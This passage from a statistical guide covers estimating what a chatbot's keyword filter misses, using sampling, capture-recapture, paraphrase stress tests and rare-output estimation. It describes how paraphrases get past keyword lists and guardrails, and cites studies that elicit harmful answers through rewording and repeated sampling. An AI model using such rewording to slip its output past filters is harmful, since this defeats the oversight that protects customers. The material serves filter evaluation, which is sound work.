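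The best allocation gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is its share of promises. For the shop, that means taking about 23% of the sample from the suspicious answers, although they make up 1.4% of all answers.

| Answers that people read | Number | Standard error of missed promises |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3,000 | 115 |
| 350 suspicious answers and 1,150 others | 1,500 | 65 |
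| All 1,348 suspicious answers and 1,652 others | 3,000 | 49 |

With half as many labels, the stratified sample has a little over half the standard error. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the sample of other answers will often contain no promises. If a person reads all the suspicious answers and finds no promises among 1,652 others, that stratum could still contain up to 178 promises by the rule of three, so the list's coverage is between 47% and 57%. If the 1,652 answers contain one promise, the range is about 41% to 57%. The remaining uncertainty comes from promises that both the list and the judge missed, and the owner can reduce it only by reading more answers that look harmless.

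Lawyers also use stratified samples to find mistakes by human reviewers. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody has read the other 4 million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so the review seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. But samples of the two reviewed groups suggest that 25,000 of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant. By these estimates, the review found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%.

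Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs who wanted stricter tests. But Forrest quotes a 2025 decision about insulin prices in which an American judge refused to accept a sample drawn only from the unread documents. The shop would have the same problem if an employee read the flagged answers and released the ones that seemed harmless. A promise released by mistake would reach the customer but could never appear in a sample of unflagged answers.

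### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, gives an estimate without a random sample. To count the fish in a pond, they catch some, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Suppose the list finds 480 promises, a separate detector finds 600, and 360 of these are the same. People have checked them all. The list found 360 of the second detector's 600 promises, or 60%. If it found the same share of all promises, the total is

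$$\hat{N} = \frac{480 \times 600}{360} = 800.$$

The two detectors found 720 different promises between them, so both missed about 80.

This total is lower than the 878 from the elusion test. The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the list is equally likely to catch a promise whether or not the second detector catches it. In practice, both will probably catch "You will receive a full refund", and both may miss "Yes, by Friday". The detectors then overlap more than they would by chance, so the formula underestimates the total and overestimates the list's coverage.

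Suppose there are 600 plainly worded promises, of which the list catches 80% and the second detector 75%. If the two are independent on these promises, both catch 360 of them. The list catches none of the indirect promises, while the second detector catches 150. Estimating the total number of indirect promises requires knowing what share of them the second detector catches.

| Share of indirect promises that the second detector catches | Indirect promises | All promises | True coverage of the list |
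|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 750 | 64% |
| 50% | 300 | 900 | 53% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 2,100 | 23% |

Every row gives the same counts of 480, 600 and 360, and therefore the same estimate of 800 promises and 60% coverage. The owner can't tell from the counts which row is true. The estimate is slightly too high if the second detector catches every indirect promise, but an owner should not count on having a detector that good.

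With more than two detectors, statisticians can allow for some violations being harder to find than others. One method, Chao's estimator, adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of violations found, where $f_1$ is the number that exactly one detector found and $f_2$ is the number that exactly two found. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts the method to document searches, to help reviewers decide when they have found enough. The adapted method worked well in simulations. But no such formula can reliably count violations of a kind that every detector misses.

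Even without assuming that the two detectors are independent, the list's coverage can't be higher than 480/720, or 67%, because the second detector found 240 promises that the list missed.

### Sampled tests in China's safety standard

China has rules for generative AI services that combine a word list with sampled tests. The first version, a technical document called TC260-003, appeared in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. SAMR, the country's market regulator, published the official Chinese text, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), and CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

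| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates | The same |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000 | The same |
| Answers that people check | At least 1,000, of which 90% must pass | The same |
| Answers that a program checks | At least 1,000 with keywords and 1,000 with a classifier, of which 90% must pass each check | At least 1,000 with keywords, a classifier or similar means, of which 90% must pass |

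An answer passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, including inciting the overthrow of the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. The 2025 standard requires a 90% pass rate, but it gives the sizes of the library and the samples in an appendix for reference. The 2024 document also only recommends a size for the library.

The pass rate applies to the model's raw output, so it measures how often the model produces forbidden content, not how much of that content an output filter would miss. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires a filter that checks the output using keywords or similar technology, but it sets no minimum coverage for that filter.

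A sample of 1,000 answers gives a reasonably precise estimate of the model's pass rate. If 900 answers pass, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 88% to 92%. A provider whose true rate is exactly 90% has roughly an even chance of reaching the 90% threshold. About 916 answers would have to pass to give 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%.

The keyword check is much harder to interpret, because a paraphrased unsafe answer passes it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe, and the keywords match 30 unsafe answers and 20 harmless ones. Human reviewers would pass 90% of the answers and the keyword check would pass 95%, so the provider would meet both thresholds even though the list misses 70% of the unsafe answers.

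The provider could find this out by running the keywords over the same 1,000 answers that people check, with no extra reading. In this example, the estimated coverage would be 30%, with an interval of 21% to 40%. Neither document tells providers to use the same answers or to compare the results.

Even then, the coverage would apply to the test questions, not to ordinary use, because the question bank has to include a minimum number of questions about every risk, however rarely users ask about it. A provider would have to sample ordinary conversations to find out what its list misses in them.

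The samples also provide little evidence about individual risks. For 14 of the 31 risks, the bank needs only 20 questions each, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten on each of those risks. If all ten answers on a risk passed, up to 26% of the model's answers on that risk could still be unsafe. If all ten failed, the overall pass rate would fall by only one percentage point.

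## How should a list be tested on wordings it has not seen?

A random sample of unflagged outputs shows what a list misses in a chatbot's current answers. It is a poor guide to what the list will miss after the company updates the model, or when a customer tries hard to get a promise. To find that out, the owner has to test the list on wordings that were not used to write it.

### Why a list looks complete to its author

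Suppose the shop's owner collects 400 refund promises and adds patterns until the list matches all of them. The list then covers 100% of those promises, but that score doesn't show whether it would catch new wordings. The owner could get the same score by copying the 400 sentences whole into the list, which would then catch almost nothing else.

Tests of language models have a similar problem, because a model may have memorised the questions during training. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two small models were less accurate on paraphrased versions of well-known test questions than on the originals.

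Setting aside some of the promises at random doesn't fully solve this. If the owner reads a random half of the 720 versions of "We will send the £40 back to your card by Friday" and writes a regular expression to match them, it will almost certainly match the other 360 too, because they contain no new wording.

### Building the test

The list's owner starts with a written rule for what counts as a promise and a set of promises, called seeds, for others to reword. Some seeds should be promises that the list missed, because promises taken from flagged answers all contain listed words.

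People and several models then paraphrase each seed. Every model repeats certain phrases, so a test written by one model partly measures that model's phrasing. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which tests whether models have forgotten particular facts, uses three models to write its test paraphrases and a fourth to write those for training. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) repeats its experiments with paraphrases from three companies' models and finds the same pattern each time. The owner can check for consistency in the same way by calculating coverage separately for each writer.

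The reference judge reads every paraphrase in context and removes any that no longer makes the promise. Simple automatic checks are a poor substitute. *Say It Another Way* (2025) compares them with human judgments and finds that they accept too many paraphrases that swap in synonyms or use a more formal style.

Guardrails can also label a text differently when only its wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guardrails on paraphrased texts. Depending on the guardrail, 36% to 75% of the texts it had confidently rated unsafe got the opposite label after rewording, compared with less than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. The unsafe groups were probably small, since three of the six figures are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%. As with ordinary answers, a judge that misses indirect promises will make the list's coverage look too high.

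The owner sorts the paraphrases into families and keeps whole families out of the set used to write the list, so that the test contains new wording. The owner also pairs each promise with a harmless statement that uses similar words, to measure false alarms.

| Family | Promise | Matched harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "We'll credit you with the full price." | "We can't credit you with the full price." |
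| Changed syntax | "Refunding you in full is the next thing we'll do." | "Refunding you in full is the one thing we can't do." |
| Description | "By tomorrow you'll be £40 better off." | "In the sale you'd have been £40 better off." |
| Context | "Go ahead." (after "Can I count on getting that £40?") | "Go ahead." (after "Can I try these on?") |

The owner can hold out each family in turn, write a list from the other three, and test it on the one held out. A list will probably do worst on the context family, where the two outputs are identical.

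### Two scores from the same paraphrases

The miss rate per paraphrase is the share of paraphrases that the list fails to flag. It is the gap, measured on this test. The other score is the chance that at least one of $k$ paraphrases of the same promise gets through, which matters when a customer can ask again or a model can try several wordings. If each paraphrase passes independently with probability $m$, that chance is

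$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

With a miss rate of 15% and five paraphrases, it is $1 - 0.85^5$, or 56%.

Real paraphrases of one promise share a subject and often a few words, so a list that catches one is more likely to catch the next. Because the paraphrases are not independent, the same miss rate of 15% can lead to very different results.

| How the misses are distributed | Chance that at least one of five passes |
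|---|---|
| All five pass for 15% of promises, and none for the rest | 15% |
| Each passes with probability 30% for half the promises, and 0% for the other half | 42% |
| Each passes independently with probability 15% | 56% |
| Never more than one of the five passes | 75% |

The last row could happen if a writer deliberately tries five different approaches and only one of them ever works on a given promise.

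Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much can depend on a few wordings. They had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions and estimated how likely several chatbots were to give a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. The study reworded questions to a model, not outputs checked against a list, so the result applies only by analogy, but it is still a good reason to measure the any-of-$k$ score directly instead of calculating it from an average.

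If people have confirmed $n$ paraphrases of a promise and $x$ of them pass the list, the chance that a random choice of $k$ includes at least one that passes is

$$1 - \binom{n-x}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 20 paraphrases of which three pass, the result for five is 60%. The owner averages this over all the promises in the test.

This score magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose 3% of the paraphrases labelled as promises no longer make the promise, and the list correctly lets them through. With five paraphrases per promise, even a perfect list would appear to fail for 14% of promises.

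Paraphrases of the same promise also give less information than unrelated sentences. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, $n$ paraphrases in groups of $k$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 paraphrases in groups of five are worth about 91, so the confidence interval is almost 50% wider than a simple calculation suggests.

### Estimating how much wording is still unseen

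A held-out test covers only the families of wordings that somebody thought of. The promises in the chatbot's own outputs can show how often it uses a wording outside those families.

Call a sentence frame that one pattern can cover a template, and suppose that 90 of the 400 collected promises use a template that occurs only once. Now remove one promise and check whether its template appears among the other 399. It doesn't for those 90, and it does for the other 310. Each removed promise stands in for a future one, so about 90/400, or 22.5%, of future promises should use a template that isn't in the collection. In general, if $f_1$ templates occur once among $n$ violations, the estimated share of future violations with a new template is

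$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma code and I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the templates are. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is at most

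$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 400 promises and 95% confidence, that is 26 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 48%. A common approximation gives a narrower interval. If $f_2$ templates occur exactly twice, the standard error is about $\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1/n)+2f_2}\,/\,n$. With 20 such templates, the standard error is 2.6 points and the interval is roughly 17% to 28%.

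The promises must be a random sample of those the chatbot makes. If the owner collects them from flagged answers, the estimate will be far too low because nearly all of those promises will use templates the list already covers. The chatbot makes about 878 promises in 100,000 answers, so collecting a random sample of 400 would require reading about 45,000 answers.

The result also depends on what counts as the same template. Treating "We'll send it Friday" and "We will send it on Friday" as different templates increases the number that occur once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) counts such paraphrases separately, so it treats its estimates as upper bounds. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studied a related estimate, the chance that a new item resembles one seen a given number of times. Yi proved that judging by resemblance instead of identity increases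 the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. The proof requires resemblance to be defined in advance, and the shop's owner should likewise define what counts as the same template before counting.

A list can still catch a new template that happens to contain listed wording. For a list that covers every known template, 22.5% is therefore an estimate of the largest gap to expect, as long as the chatbot and its customers stay the same.

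An owner might keep collecting promises until the estimate looks low enough, but repeated checking makes it more likely that a lucky run ends the search too soon. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet that the share of new failures is below some level $u$. The bettor starts with 1 and multiplies it after each observation by

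$$1+\lambda(u-x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the observation is a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the true share is still $u$ or more, the bettor's money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

Suppose the owner starts betting after the first 400 promises, with $u = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Each promise with a familiar template multiplies the money by 1.05, and each promise with a new template multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 promises in a row with familiar templates, the money passes 20 and the owner can stop. Recovering from one new template takes about 12 familiar ones. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

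Li and colleagues tried this test on records of coding agents whose failures a model had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When they used an imperfect automatic labeller and checked only some of its labels, they needed only 896 true labels, but the test took 8,943 sessions.

### Plotting coverage as the list grows

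A growth curve shows whether more work on the list is worthwhile. The owner puts the collected promises in random order, writes a list from the first 50, extends it using the first 100, and so on. The owner then tests every version on the same fresh promises, none of which were used to write the list, and plots how many each version catches. A single order may be lucky, so a program can repeat the count for many orders, treating a fresh promise as covered if its template has already appeared among the promises used so far. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* averages its curves over 150 orders.

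For the shop, the results might look like this:

| Promises used to write the list | Coverage of those promises | Coverage of fresh promises | False alarms per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 43% | 3 |
| 100 | 100% | 58% | 5 |
| 200 | 100% | 69% | 8 |
| 400 | 100% | 78% | 13 |

The second column never changes, so it cannot measure progress. Going from 200 promises to 400 raises coverage of fresh promises by nine percentage points. With about nine promises in every 1,000 answers, that catches less than one more promise per 1,000 answers and raises five more false alarms.

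The owner can also estimate how the curve will continue. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) gives the slope of the unseen share as $-2f_2/n^2$. With 20 templates seen twice among 400 promises, the slope is −0.00025, so another 100 promises would lower the unseen share by about 2.5 percentage points. If the curve levels off well below 100%, the shop would gain more from adding a second check based on meaning.

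### Outputs too rare to find by sampling

Even a tiny miss rate can matter for a large service. If one output in 100,000 is a violation that the list misses, a chatbot that writes ten million outputs a day lets through 100 of them daily. A random sample of 3,000 outputs has only a 3% chance of containing one.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication and notes that the result depends heavily on how failure is defined. A count of zero also needs a confidence interval. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports a rate of zero errors per million queries for one model at the highest severity level. But the evaluation used about 4,000 queries, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 750 per million.

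An older study shows that the worst output gets worse as the sample grows. In *Cedille*, Müller and Laurent (2022) generated unprompted text from their French model, Cedille, and four others, and used Detoxify to score its toxicity from 0 to 1. After 100 texts, the expected highest score was 0.41 for GPT-fr, 0.48 for Cedille, and between 0.54 and 0.64 for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J. After 10,000 texts, it had reached 1.0 for the last three. Because a maximum can only rise as samples are added, worst-case scores are comparable only between samples of the same size. The highest score may also be a false alarm by the classifier rather than a toxic text.

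Angell and colleagues found the same effect in newer models. They put 313 harmful questions to five chatbots without a jailbreak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it wrote one answer to each, always choosing the most likely token. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase may come from mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time.

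### Making rare outputs common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling finds rare events with fewer samples by drawing from a distribution $q$ in which they are common. If the original distribution is $p$ and $h(x)$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

A violation that is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ counts as only a thousandth of a violation.

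Wu and Hilton (2024) used this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to estimate how often random inputs make a model choose a particular token. They tested models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by today's standards. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

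In a comparison of two importance sampling methods and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity or scores, importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The better extrapolation method splits each internal state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 states provide a million combinations.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic because a developer could easily filter them out. So their method estimates the probability of outputs that a word list can already catch. They suggest the same approach could use another model's judgment of a whole text. For the shop, $h(x)$ would be 1 when the reference judge finds a promise and the text matches nothing on the list.

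In a successor paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) address a weakness of importance sampling, which often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it never finds an input that produces them. Their method approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the internal states pass each of nine stages, the probability is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. The method was more accurate than the best extrapolation method for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate for the two-layer model. But that older method tends to overestimate, so it can be the better choice when underestimating a risk is much worse than overestimating it. They also tested only single tokens in small models.

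Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole answers from chatbots. They changed a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected the estimates for the change. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. It needed only 500 samples to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

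This could help measure a word list, but only if the altered model produces violations that the list misses. If the model makes more promises but nearly all of them are worded "You will receive a full refund", a few hundred samples may contain no paraphrases. The owner also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial chatbot usually don't have.

### Forecasting from near misses

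Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the worst case among many queries from a much smaller test. For each test query, they calculate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries.

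Suppose the shop finds that one customer question in 100 leads to an unlisted promise in at least 0.1% of answers, and one in 1,000 does so in at least 1%. Extending the line through these two points gives a forecast of at least 4.6% for one question in 10,000 and at least 13% for one in 100,000, although the shop has tested only 1,000 questions.

Jones and colleagues tested how well results from 100 to 1,000 queries could forecast results for up to 90,000. For dangerous instructions, the predicted worst case was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

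Most of these forecasts estimate the probability of one fixed sentence, and Jones and colleagues point out that they miss the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but a keyword is a one-word list, so the experiment still missed any correct instructions that avoided it. To forecast paraphrased promises, the shop would need a judge to read many answers to each question.

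The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will get later. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word from a blocklist. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

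This can happen when a rare kind of input is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the ordinary inputs. A shop that tests its chatbot only with polite questions may get a line that fits those tests very well but is useless for forecasting what happens with customers who argue. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but by a median factor of only 3.3 on the toxic prompts when they limited how much the training could change the model.

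Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for unseen queries, with good results. But they seem to have split the 7,725 rewordings at random, which would put versions of nearly every question in both the test and the data they were predicting. That would make forecasting easier than it is for new questions, as with the shop's 720 sentences.

Another option is to run a new model on a random sample of real conversations before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the estimated rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates seen after release, on a logarithmic scale. The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. A shop could use its own past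 conversations to check whether its list still works before it switches to a new model.

### What to report

The results should have a separate row for each degree of pressure. The table uses invented figures for the shop, and its unprompted row comes from the earlier sample of unflagged answers.

| Condition | Texts tested | Coverage | 95% interval | False alarms | Promises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
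| Unprompted | 100,000 answers; people read all flagged answers and 3,000 others | 55% | 41–70% | 120 (0.1% of harmless answers) | 4.0 per 1,000 answers |
| Model told the list | 3,000 answers; people read all | 11% (2 of 18) | 1–35% | 3 (0.1% of harmless answers) | 5.3 per 1,000 answers |
| Deliberate paraphrase | 200 held-out paraphrases of 40 promises | 15% (30 of 200) | 8–22% | 24 of 200 matched sentences (12%) | At least one of five for 39 of the 40 promises |

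Telling the model what was on the list reduced promises from about 8.8 to 6.0 per 1,000 answers. More promises seem to have got past the list, but the interval for that figure runs from about 3 to 9 per 1,000, so the owner can't tell whether the instruction did harm. The 12% false alarm rate in the last row doesn't apply to ordinary answers, because the owner chose the sentences in that row for their resemblance to promises. The interval in that row allows for a correlation of 0.3 between paraphrases of the same promise.

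The owner should also record the date, the questions, and the versions of the model, the list and the judge. If the questions or any of the versions change, the owner should repeat the first two tests. The third test needs new paraphrases as soon as anyone has used the old ones to improve the list.
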